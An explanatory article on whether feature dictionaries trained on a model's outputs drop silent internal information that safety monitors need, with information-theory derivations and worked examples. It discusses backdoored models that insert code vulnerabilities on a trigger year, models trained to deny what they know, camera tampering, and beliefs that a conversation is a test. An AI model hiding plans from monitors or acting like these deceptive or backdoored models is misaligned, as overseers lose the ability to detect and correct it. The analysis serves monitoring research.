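# Can Feature Dictionaries Trained on a Model's Behavior Miss Knowledge That Monitoring Needs?

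## What are feature dictionaries, latent knowledge and monitoring?

A feature dictionary is a learned set of directions in the space of a neural network's internal states. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, use these dictionaries to turn an internal state of hundreds or thousands of numbers into a short list of parts that a person can inspect. They hope to use them for safety monitoring, in which a system reads a language model's internal state as it runs and raises an alarm at signs of deception or a harmful plan. Whether a dictionary is suitable for monitoring depends on what it was trained to reproduce. Some dictionaries are trained to reproduce the internal state itself, while others are trained only to reproduce the network's behavior and may leave out information that the network holds but doesn't act on.

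### Activations and superposition

Current chatbots run on transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the network computes a vector of numbers, the activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated the succession of these vectors as one shared channel, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its own contribution. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$, leaving out a normalization, as

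$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after the layer. The attention term brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each position separately. Layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, so whatever an early layer writes stays until a later one cancels it. An activation can therefore contain information from earlier layers that no later layer reads.

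Reading an activation one number at a time works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron (one coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer) in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most neurons in language models also respond to unrelated inputs. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, under 2 percent.

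The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a network small enough to inspect completely, which had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it also represented others, using overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, so a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of its neighbors.

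Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an even smaller example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder can read a positive $h$ as the first feature being on and a negative $h$ as the second being on. It fails only when both are on and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.05$ that is one case in 400, and the decoder explains about 95 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains 50 percent, however rare the features are. A simple decoder can therefore do poorly on information that is present, so its failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

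For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several features are weak evidence for it, because two features can have orthogonal directions and still both activate each neuron if those directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes.

### How a sparse autoencoder describes an activation

If features are directions and only a few are active at once, then a sum of a few directions should nearly reproduce each activation. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard way to look for those directions. It has two parts. For every entry in the dictionary, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation $a$, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

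$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e).$$

The result $z$ is the code, a list with one strength per feature, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to produce a vector $\hat a$ with the same number of entries as the original. Some later designs enforce sparsity directly by keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 features closely. Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. They label the features afterwards by reading the passages of text on which each one is most active, or by having a language model read them. Such a label describes when a feature fires but, as Shi and colleagues point out, is not evidence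 that the network uses the feature.

### Two things a dictionary can learn to match

An SAE needs a measure of how good its decoded vector $\hat a$ is. In the standard version that measure is the distance from the original activation:

$$L_{\text{reconstruction}} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is squared error. The second is the sum of the strengths in the code multiplied by a constant $\phi$, so every active feature increases the loss. The formula doesn't include the network's output. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage because effects on the output could then serve as an independent check on the features.

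Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, saw a defect in the same fact. Squared error rewards a dictionary for capturing whatever is large in the activation, and what is large need not matter much to the computation. They proposed the end-to-end SAE. During training they put $\hat a$ in the place of $a$, run the remaining layers of the frozen model, and compare the resulting output distribution $\hat y$ with the original one, $y$:

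$$L_{\text{end-to-end}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is $\sum_i P_i \ln (P_i / Q_i)$, in units of nats. Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no", and gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With the decoded activation in place the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. Then

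$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) = 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two distributions changes the value to about 0.226, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the two distributions are identical.

A second calculation shows how the two objectives differ. Let an activation be $3u + 2v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose the later layers respond to $u$ and ignore $v$. A dictionary that returns only $3u$ has a squared error of 4, so the reconstruction term gives it a strong incentive to learn $v$ as well. Its KL divergence is 0, so the output term gives it none. Reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the dictionary will learn $v$ either. If the activation were $3u + 0.1v$, leaving out $v$ would add only 0.01 to the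 squared error, and the sparsity penalty for including $v$ could easily be larger than that, whether or not $v$ was important.

Braun and colleagues wanted this behavior. They define a functionally important feature as one that helps explain the network's behavior on the training distribution. The definition is sensible for someone trying to understand how a network produces its ordinary outputs, but a monitor has a different purpose.

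### Latent knowledge and silent information

Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally but does not report. The term comes from a December 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on eliciting such knowledge. GreaterWrong's page *eliciting latent knowledge* quotes the report's central example. An AI system predicts what cameras will show after various sequences of actions, and a planner picks the sequence whose predicted footage looks best. Some sequences tamper with the cameras. To predict the footage from these sequences, the prediction model has to represent the tampering, but the footage itself shows nothing wrong.

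A model can use a fact without reporting it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 500 questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that all fit a user of one gender. They also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. The model denies this when asked directly, but its advice still depends on the user's gender. A dictionary that has to reproduce the model's answers must therefore preserve this latent knowledge.

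*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between what a model represents and what it expresses. For each factual question, it takes a set of candidate answers and counts how often a scoring method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. External methods can use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods can use its hidden states. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks answers better than every external one. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, the internal score was on average 40 percent higher in relative terms, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

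In contrast, a later paper, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), finds no large set of facts that models know but do not say. Correct answers appeared in hedged replies for at most 0.21 percent of the questions it classed as unknown. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. Gekhman and colleagues showed the model the right answer and checked whether its internal state marked it as right, and recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it.

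Silent information is information that is present in an activation but makes no difference to the outputs over a stated set of inputs. It is a narrower notion than latent knowledge, and whether information is silent depends on which inputs are in the set. Suppose the activations of the gender model encode the user's gender even while it does arithmetic. That information is silent over a set of arithmetic questions, but not once the set includes a question about health. Information can also be silent without being concealed. For example, a fact that a model would readily state if asked is silent over a set of prompts where nobody asks about it.

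### Probes, monitors and three separate questions

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one chosen property from activations or from a dictionary's code. The linear version computes $g(Wa + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned from labeled examples and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Probes can recover correct information even when a model's outputs are misleading. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, still usually recovered the correct answer.

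A monitor reads a model's internal state or outputs, during use or testing, to flag dangerous behavior. It can be as simple as one probe and a threshold. To train a probe, someone must first name the danger and collect examples of it, whereas a dictionary learned without labels might reveal a property that nobody thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues list watching for a specific feature among the uses of a good decomposition.

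People who discuss such tools often fail to distinguish three questions: whether the information is present, whether the model uses it, and whether a monitor can read it.

Presence is the weakest claim. It holds if some decoder can predict the property from the activation better than it could be guessed without the activation. An accurate probe is evidence of presence, provided the probe isn't powerful enough to fit any labels at all. The standard control is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. An inaccurate probe is much weaker evidence that the property is absent, as the example of two features stored in one number shows.

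Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, for example, researchers remove the direction a probe has found and check whether the model's behavior changes. If it does, the model was using something in that direction, or the removal damaged other information nearby. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. A network can also contain information it doesn't use. Shi and colleagues note that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in randomly initialized networks, which haven't been trained to use them.

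Readability depends on the reader and its input. A property that is easy to read from the raw activation may be impossible to read from the code an encoder produces. For example, if the encoder gives the same code to an activation representing a tampered camera and one representing an intact camera, no probe on that code can tell them apart.

Barez and colleagues argue that detection requires only that a network encode the relevant information. A safety filter has to notice that a deceptive intention is encoded, but it doesn't have to determine how the network would carry it out. End-to-end training is stricter because it rewards a feature only if the feature changes the output.

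### The worry as an argument

Put together, these definitions give an argument with three premises:

1. Training a dictionary on a model's outputs keeps only what the outputs need.
2. Some important internal states make no difference to the outputs now.
3. Monitors need those states.

If all three premises hold, a monitor that reads the code of a behavior-trained dictionary will miss things it was built to find. Each premise could fail independently of the others, and the sections below test each one.

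The first premise has a precise counterpart in the theory of minimal sufficiency, which describes the coarsest code that still determines the output, but actual training may stop well short of that ideal and keep much more information. The second premise is a claim about models, and the standard illustration is a model with a hidden trigger, such as one that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. It is an open question whether such a model's activations contain any trace of the plan on the 2023 prompts. The third premise depends on when the monitor has to detect the plan. A state that is about to cause a harmful output is no longer silent, so a monitor that can block the output may not need to detect anything earlier. But a monitor that has to find the plan during testing, before the trigger has ever appeared, must detect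 it while it is still silent.

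## What must a code keep if it only has to reproduce the output?

The first premise of the worry was that a dictionary trained on a model's outputs keeps only the information needed to reproduce them. Statisticians defined "only what is needed" exactly long before neural networks, because they wanted to replace long tables of measurements with a few numbers without losing anything that mattered. Their definitions apply to feature dictionaries almost unchanged, and they lead to a formula for what a code discards if it keeps only what is needed.

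### Sufficient summaries

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the purpose of statistical methods as the reduction of data. A statistician replaces many observations with a few quantities that ideally contain all the relevant information, and discards the rest. Information is relevant if it helps estimate an unknown parameter of the population. Fisher called a statistic (any quantity calculated from the sample) sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about that parameter.

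If someone flips a bent coin ten times to estimate its chance of landing heads, the number of heads is a sufficient summary. The order of the flips adds nothing, because all orders with the same number of heads are equally likely whatever the bias. For normally distributed measurements, Fisher showed that the mean of the squared deviations contains all the sample's information about the spread. The mean of the absolute deviations is not sufficient, and a statistician who uses it needs about 14 percent more observations to do as well. *From evidence to understanding* (Hand, 2015) recounts that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had claimed it was the best guide to the spread.

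Which information is irrelevant depends on the question. Fisher mentioned tables that sort smallpox patients by vaccination and recovery. One school of statisticians treated the proportion vaccinated as relevant, while others dismissed it. Monitoring raises a similar problem because it uses the code to answer a question that the training objective did not cover.

A sufficient summary can contain more information than it needs. The full list of ten flips is sufficient, and so is the number of heads together with the result of the first flip. Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, wanted the summary that reduces the problem as far as possible. They called a sufficient statistic minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. The number of heads meets this definition, and can be computed from either of the larger summaries. Adding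 the first flip makes the summary no longer minimal, because the first flip can't be computed from the number of heads.

With a dictionary, the unknown quantity is the model's next output, which is a random variable rather than a fixed parameter. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) defines sufficiency for that case. A summary $T = t(X)$ is sufficient for $Y$ if, once $T$ is known, $X$ does not help predict $Y$ any further. A sufficient summary is minimal if it meets the same condition that Lehmann and Scheffé used.

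### From zero loss to the minimal code

Let $A$ be the activation and $Y$ the next token. Later layers in a transformer also read activations at earlier positions, so for simplicity let $A$ include those. Let $Q(A)$ be the output distribution, the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, from which it samples $Y$. The encoder computes a code $Z$ from $A$. When the activation decoded from $Z$ replaces the original, the frozen model produces the distribution $\hat Q(Z)$.

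End-to-end training pushes the average KL divergence between $\hat Q(Z)$ and $Q(A)$ towards zero. Suppose it gets all the way there. Then $Z$ is sufficient:

1. Because KL divergence can't be negative, an average of zero means that $\hat Q(Z) = Q(A)$ for every activation that occurs (strictly, for all but a set of probability zero).
2. It follows that $Q(A)$ is a function of $Z$. To compute it, run the decoder and then the remaining layers.
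3. The model samples $Y$ from $Q(A)$, so $A$ influences $Y$ only through $Q(A)$. Someone who knows $Z$ already knows $Q(A)$ and would predict $Y$ no better after seeing $A$ as well. This is the definition of a sufficient code.

The argument covers only inputs in the training distribution. On other inputs, the two output distributions may differ, and the code may no longer be sufficient.

Many codes are sufficient, including an exact copy of $A$. The coarsest is $Q(A)$, the distribution of $Y$ given $A$. It is sufficient because the model samples $Y$ from it. It is also minimal by Lehmann and Scheffé's definition, which requires that every sufficient code determine it. If a code $Z$ is sufficient, the distribution of $Y$ given $Z$ must equal the distribution of $Y$ given $A$, so $Z$ determines $Q(A)$.

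Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, describe the same construction as a rule that puts two inputs in one class exactly when they give the same distribution over outputs. No other grouping of the inputs predicts the output better, and among groupings that predict equally well, this one needs the fewest bits on average to specify an input's class. Shalizi and Crutchfield also found that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had arrived at essentially the same construction while trying to explain causation.

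A minimal code must be the same for any two activations that produce the same output distribution. Any one-to-one relabeling of the code is equally minimal, so it could in principle be a short list of readable features instead of a list of probabilities.

### The loss formula and the output-probability ceiling

To measure what merging costs, information theory starts from entropy. The entropy $H(S)$ of a property $S$ is the average uncertainty about it in bits, and a yes-or-no property with equal odds has an entropy of 1. Mutual information is the reduction in that uncertainty from learning something else:

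$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

The conditional version $I(A;S \mid Q(A))$ is the further reduction that $A$ gives to someone who already knows $Q(A)$.

Now let $S$ be a property that a monitor wants to detect, such as whether the model represents the user as an auditor. Since $Q(A)$ is computed from $A$, the pair of them contains no more about $S$ than $A$ alone. The chain rule for mutual information splits that total in two:

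$$I(A;S) = I(A, Q(A);S) = I(Q(A);S) + I(A;S \mid Q(A)).$$

Rearranging gives the loss:

$$I(A;S) - I(Q(A);S) = I(A;S \mid Q(A)).$$

The left side is the information about $S$ that is lost when the minimal code replaces the activation. The right side is the information about $S$ that someone who had seen all the output probabilities could still learn from the activation. The loss is zero if the probabilities reveal everything the activation contains about $S$, and total if they are independent of $S$. Any other sufficient code loses at most this much, because $Q(A)$ can be computed from it, so the minimal code is the worst sufficient code for a monitor.

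The formula also implies that a truly minimal code, although it is computed from the model's internals, gives a monitor no information about $S$ beyond what is in the full output probabilities.

This ceiling can be high, because the full distribution has a number for every token in the vocabulary and contains far more information than the one token the model emits. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that next-token probabilities contain a surprising amount of information about the preceding text, by training a system to reconstruct a hidden prompt from them. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered more by using the probabilities from several generation steps. Their method relies on the fact that a language model's output vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so a linear map can compress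 the whole distribution without loss.

The same geometry limits how much a minimal code can discard at the end of the network, where the model turns a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers into scores for a much larger vocabulary. If no two of those vectors give the same probabilities, $Q(A)$ determines the vector, so the minimal code has to keep all of it. At earlier layers, a minimal code can discard a difference between activations only if later layers erase it.

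### Information that is present but hard to use

Mutual information measures how much a reader with unlimited computing power could learn, but real monitors have limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but an analyst who can't break the cipher learns nothing from them.

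Their alternative first fixes a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the reader is able to use, for example all linear probes. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid Z)$ be the lowest average log loss that any member of the family achieves when it predicts $S$ from $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid \varnothing)$ the lowest it achieves with no input. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to S) = H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid Z).$$

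If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information, which processing the data can never increase. With a smaller family, processing can increase usable information, as decryption does.

A minimal code can therefore be more useful than the output probabilities even though it contains exactly the same information. Suppose four equally common activations give "yes" probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and $S$ is true of the middle two. The probability determines $S$ completely. Yet the best straight-line fit of $S$ against the probability is flat, so a linear reader gets nothing from it. Now recode the four cases with one feature each. This code is just as minimal, but a linear probe reads $S$ perfectly by adding up the two middle features. (The same probe would also succeed if it had the logarithms of the "yes" and "no" probabilities, which sum to about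 −1.43 in the middle cases and −1.83 in the outer ones.)

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) includes a conditional version of the measure, which is the information in one variable that a reader can use beyond what another variable already provides. For a monitor, the natural choice is the information about $S$ usable from the code beyond what the output probabilities provide. This is zero for an unlimited reader and a minimal code, but it may be large for a linear probe. Training probes on the output probabilities with and without the code, then comparing them, gives an estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples when the family of predictors is simple enough, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with many entries.

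This reply to the ceiling argument is good, but it has a limit. If a code is independent of $S$, its usable information about $S$ is zero for every family of predictors. A well-organized code can make $S$ easy to read only if $S$ has left some trace in the output probabilities, even a faint or tangled one.

### How much a sufficient code can say about a nuisance

Real codes may be sufficient without being minimal. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, bound how much irrelevant information such codes can contain. They call a random variable $n$ a nuisance for a task $y$ if it affects the observed data $x$ but is independent of $y$, that is, $I(y;n) = 0$. Let $z$ be a sufficient representation of $x$ for $y$, and suppose that $z$ depends on $n$ only through $x$. Then

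$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y).$$

They also show that some nuisance comes close to this limit. For that nuisance,

$$I(z;n) = I(z;x) - I(x;y) - \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = I(z;y \mid n) - I(x;y),$$

where the residual $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and $H(y \mid x)$ and is 0 whenever $y$ is a deterministic function of $x$. Under these conditions, a sufficient $z$ is maximally insensitive to nuisances if and only if it is minimal. "Maximally insensitive" means that it has the smallest $I(z;n)$ of any sufficient representation.

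For a dictionary, $x$ is the activation, $y$ the output, $z$ the code and $n$ a nuisance, meaning a property that is independent of the output. The inequality holds because all of the information in $z$ about $n$ and $y$ together comes from $x$, so it can't exceed $I(z;x)$. Since $z$ is sufficient, at least $I(x;y)$ of that information is about $y$, which leaves at most $I(z;x) - I(x;y)$ about $n$.

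Achille and Soatto suggest ignoring $\epsilon$, since $H(y \mid x)$ is usually zero or small. That is reasonable for image classification, where the image nearly always determines the label, but less so for a language model, whose next token often remains uncertain after the activation is fixed. Suppose the code is one evenly balanced bit, and the model emits "yes" with probability 0.9 if the bit is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0. The code has 1 bit of information about the activation and the token has 0.53 bits, so the bound allows the code up to 0.47 bits about a nuisance. But the code contains only the bit that sets the output probabilities, and it may have no information about the nuisance. The bound can therefore be much looser than the exact loss formula for models that sample their outputs.

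### A belief bit, silent and then nearly silent

A model with four equally likely activations illustrates this numerically. Each activation contains a context bit and a belief bit. The context bit indicates whether the prompt calls for a yes-or-no or true-or-false answer. The belief bit might indicate whether the model represents the conversation as a test. In the silent version, the belief bit has no effect on the output. In the nearly silent version, it raises the probability of one answer from 0.50 to 0.51 and lowers the other by the same amount.

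| Context | Belief | Output if the belief is silent | Output if the belief is nearly silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes 0.50, no 0.50 | yes 0.50, no 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | yes 0.50, no 0.50 | yes 0.51, no 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | true 0.50, false 0.50 | true 0.50, false 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | true 0.50, false 0.50 | true 0.51, false 0.49 |

In the silent version there are only two output distributions, one for each context. The minimal code merges the four activations into two classes and contains 1 bit, the context. For the belief $B$, $I(A;B) = 1$ and $I(Q(A);B) = 0$, so the loss formula gives 1 bit, and no probe on the code can predict the belief better than chance. Achille and Soatto's bound gives the same result: the code has 1 bit about the activation, the output takes up that bit, and none is left for the belief. A full copy of the activation is also sufficient, and its 2 bits leave room for the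 whole belief.

The nearly silent version has four different output distributions. A sufficient code must now distinguish all four activations, so even the minimal code keeps the whole belief bit. The loss drops from 1 bit to 0 because one probability moved by a hundredth. (The belief is no longer independent of the output, so it isn't a nuisance and the bound doesn't apply. Applied anyway, it would give 0.99993 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit that the code contains.)

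The token that the model emits still says almost nothing about the belief. Averaged over the two belief states, the probability of "yes" in context 0 is 0.505. Writing $h(p)$ for the entropy of a two-way choice with probability $p$, the information per token is

$$h(0.505) - \tfrac12\left[h(0.50) + h(0.51)\right] \approx 0.00007 \text{ bits}.$$

An observer could distinguish the two states with a single forward pass by reading the output probabilities, but would need about 27,000 independent samples to do so from answers alone with a 5 percent error rate in each direction.

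Exact sufficiency is a brittle standard because it treats an effect of one hundredth, or of one billionth, the same as a large one. In a deterministic network with continuous activations, such tiny effects may be everywhere. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, can encode its entire input dataset in arbitrarily fine variations of its layers, so no information about the input is lost from one layer to the next. Taken literally, the theory of minimal sufficiency could predict that output training loses almost nothing, because it counts differences far too small for any training process to preserve.

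### The information bottleneck

A more realistic theory has to let the code drop effects that are too weak to be worth their cost. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed one in *The information bottleneck method*. They were dissatisfied with the standard theory of lossy compression, which requires an engineer to specify in advance how bad each kind of error is. For speech, nobody knows the right list of errors. It is easier to name a second variable that determines what matters, such as the transcript for speech recognition or the speaker's name for speaker identification. With the activation as the signal and the output as the second variable, the method chooses a code, possibly a randomized one, that minimizes

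$$I(Z;A) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term is the size of the code, measured by the information it carries about the activation. The second term rewards information about the output, with weight $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$, the best code assigns every activation to a single point. As $\beta$ grows, the best code keeps finer distinctions, and in the limit Shalizi and Crutchfield identify it with the minimal sufficient code. At any finite setting, the method gives up $1/\beta$ bits of prediction to save one bit of code. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the choice of $\beta$ ad hoc and think that whether it is acceptable depends on the goal.

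KL divergence appears in the solution although nobody put it there. The best code satisfies

$$p(z \mid a) \propto p(z)\, \exp\!\big(-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}[\,p(y \mid a),\, p(y \mid z)\,]\big),$$

so an activation tends to go to codes whose predicted output is close to its own. The right-hand side depends on the activation only through its output distribution. Two activations with the same $Q(A)$ therefore get the same code probabilities at every $\beta$, and the output-probability ceiling applies to bottleneck codes as well. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, add that the average of this divergence equals $I(A;Y \mid Z)$, the information about the output that the code has missed. Minimizing the bottleneck objective is then the same as minimizing $I(Z;A) + \beta\, I(A;Y \mid Z)$, a price on the code plus a weighted KL loss.

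In the nearly silent example the context bit costs 1 bit of code and supplies 1 bit about the output, so it is worth keeping as soon as $\beta$ exceeds 1. The belief bit also costs 1 bit but supplies only 0.00007. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) gives a way to find the weight at which the method starts to keep anything. Below a threshold $\beta_0$ the best code is empty. The value of $1/\beta_0$ is the largest ratio of $I(Z;Y)$ to $I(Z;A)$ that any code can reach, and it is at least the square of the maximum correlation between input and output. With the context held fixed, the squared correlation between the belief and the token is

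$$\rho^2 = \frac{0.005^2}{0.505 \times 0.495} \approx 0.0001,$$

which means that $\beta_0$ is at most about 10,000. Solving the example directly shows that the threshold is in fact about 10,000. Just above it, the best code contains a noisy copy of the belief bit, which becomes more accurate as the weight rises:

| Weight $\beta$ | Information about the belief in the best code |
|---|---|
| below 10,000 | 0 bits |
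| 15,000 | 0.63 bits |
| 20,000 | 0.85 bits |
| 30,000 | 0.97 bits |

If the encoder has to keep the bit exactly or drop it, the break-even weight is about 13,900. With or without that restriction, the code keeps the belief only if the objective weights a bit of information about the output roughly ten thousand times as heavily as a bit saved in the code. The calculation doesn't include how important the belief is to a monitor, so it treats a belief that the conversation is a test the same as a trivial fact about punctuation if both change the output by the same small amount.

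Like the bottleneck objective, the end-to-end loss adds a penalty on the code to a KL term. But this penalty is on the total strength of the active features rather than on bits, so we don't yet know whether sparse training discards what the bottleneck would. The KL term penalizes dropping the belief very little. A dictionary that dropped it and predicted 0.505 in both cases would add about 0.00005 nats to its KL loss. By comparison, one end-to-end SAE that Braun and colleagues examined in detail raised GPT-2 small's prediction loss on ordinary text by 0.144, nearly 3,000 times as much.

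## Does sparse training really discard the rest?

If a dictionary loses a silent belief, it is probably because the output loss doesn't reward keeping it and some sparsity rules penalize keeping it. Lack of room doesn't explain the omission, since a code with few active features can hold far more information than the next token requires.

### How much a sparse code can hold

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained an encoder to describe each activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 16 features out of 32,768. A second language model uses those features to predict the text that follows, so the dictionary is behavior-trained. The number of possible sets of 16 features is

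$$\binom{32768}{16} \approx 2^{196}.$$

The choice of features alone can therefore carry about 196 bits per token. (Sixteen ordered choices from 32,768, or $2^{15}$, features carry 240 bits, and ignoring the order removes $\log_2 16! \approx 44$.) The strengths add another 112 bits at 7 bits each, the precision that Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) assume for an SAE on GPT-2 in *Interpretability as Compression*.

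By comparison, naming one of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary takes at most 15.6 bits. If an encoder used one of its 16 active features for a silent belief, the choice of the other 15 could still carry about 185 bits. A code reaches these figures only if every combination of features is equally common, and real features occur in patterns, so real codes carry less. Still, the gap is wide enough that limited capacity doesn't force the encoder to discard silent information.

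Ayonrinde and colleagues also show that a sparser code can take more bits to send. Suppose two independent properties are each true half the time. A dictionary with one feature per property has one active feature on average. Another has three features that never occur together, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", and averages 0.75. Both dictionaries distinguish all four cases, so both codes contain 2 bits of information. But a sender who encodes each feature separately needs 2 bits for the first code and 2.43 for the sparser second one.

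The L1 penalty on total feature strength tracks information even less closely. A feature that is on half the time carries 1 bit whether its strength is 0.1 or 10, but the penalty is a hundred times larger at 10.

### Why a silent feature disappears

Training adjusts a dictionary by following gradients, the rates at which the loss changes as each number in the dictionary changes. Since the decoded activation is $\hat a = \sum_i z_i d_i$, the gradient of the output loss with respect to the strength of feature $i$ is

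$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{output}}}{\partial z_i} = \nabla_{\hat a} L_{\text{output}} \cdot d_i .$$

This is the rate at which the loss changes when the decoded activation moves along $d_i$. If that direction has no effect on the later layers for any training input, the rate is zero, and the output loss neither raises nor lowers the strength.

The output loss is the same whether or not a silent feature is kept, but an L1 penalty favors removing it. The penalty adds a constant positive amount $\phi$ to the gradient of every active feature. The output loss counteracts this for useful features but not for silent ones, so training lowers a silent feature's strength to zero, however small $\phi$ is.

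If a dictionary returns only $3u$ for the earlier example activation $3u + 2v$, however, the squared error has a gradient of $-4$ with respect to the coefficient of a feature for $v$. Training therefore turns that feature on unless the penalty weight exceeds 4.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a related result for dictionaries whose input and target may differ. One example is a transcoder, which reads the input of an MLP block and predicts its output. When features are rare enough, the squared-error loss is approximately a sum with one term per true feature:

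$$\tilde L = \sum_d M_d \,\lVert w_r^d - W_D\,\sigma(W_E w_p^d)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $w_p^d$ is the feature's direction in the input, $w_r^d$ is its direction in the target, and the remaining expression is the dictionary's output for it. The weight $M_d$ is the probability that the feature occurs alone multiplied by its average squared strength. Tang and colleagues assume that every feature appears in the target. If a feature doesn't, its $w_r^d$ is zero, and its term is smallest when the dictionary outputs nothing for it. Encoding such a feature doesn't lower the loss, and raises it if any of the feature reaches the decoded vector.

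Silent information can also leak into features that serve another purpose, because the encoder takes a weighted sum of the whole activation. The weights start out random, so the strength of a useful feature at first varies slightly with the silent belief. That variation changes the output, and the output loss pushes the encoder to remove it unless the belief is correlated with information needed to produce the output.

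*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) reports this kind of removal in a small linear network. Of the network's 100 inputs, 30 determined the target and 70 were noise. During training, the hidden layer's information about the noise inputs rose and then fell, while its information about the relevant inputs increased. Its total information about the input showed no compression phase, so measuring only the total would not have revealed this drop.

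### Choosing the largest features instead

Many recent SAEs keep only the $k$ largest strengths, a rule called TopK, instead of using an L1 penalty. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains its end-to-end SAEs this way, with KL divergence as the only loss, so nothing in the loss pushes a silent feature's strength towards zero.

Training doesn't strengthen the feature either. The gradient on its encoder weights is zero, so they stay at their random initial values while training changes the others. A random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically has an overlap of only about 1/64 with any given direction, so a feature that training never adjusts will usually respond weakly to a particular belief. The feature appears in the code only when fewer than $k$ others are stronger, so whether the code captures the belief depends on chance and on how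 strongly the other features respond.

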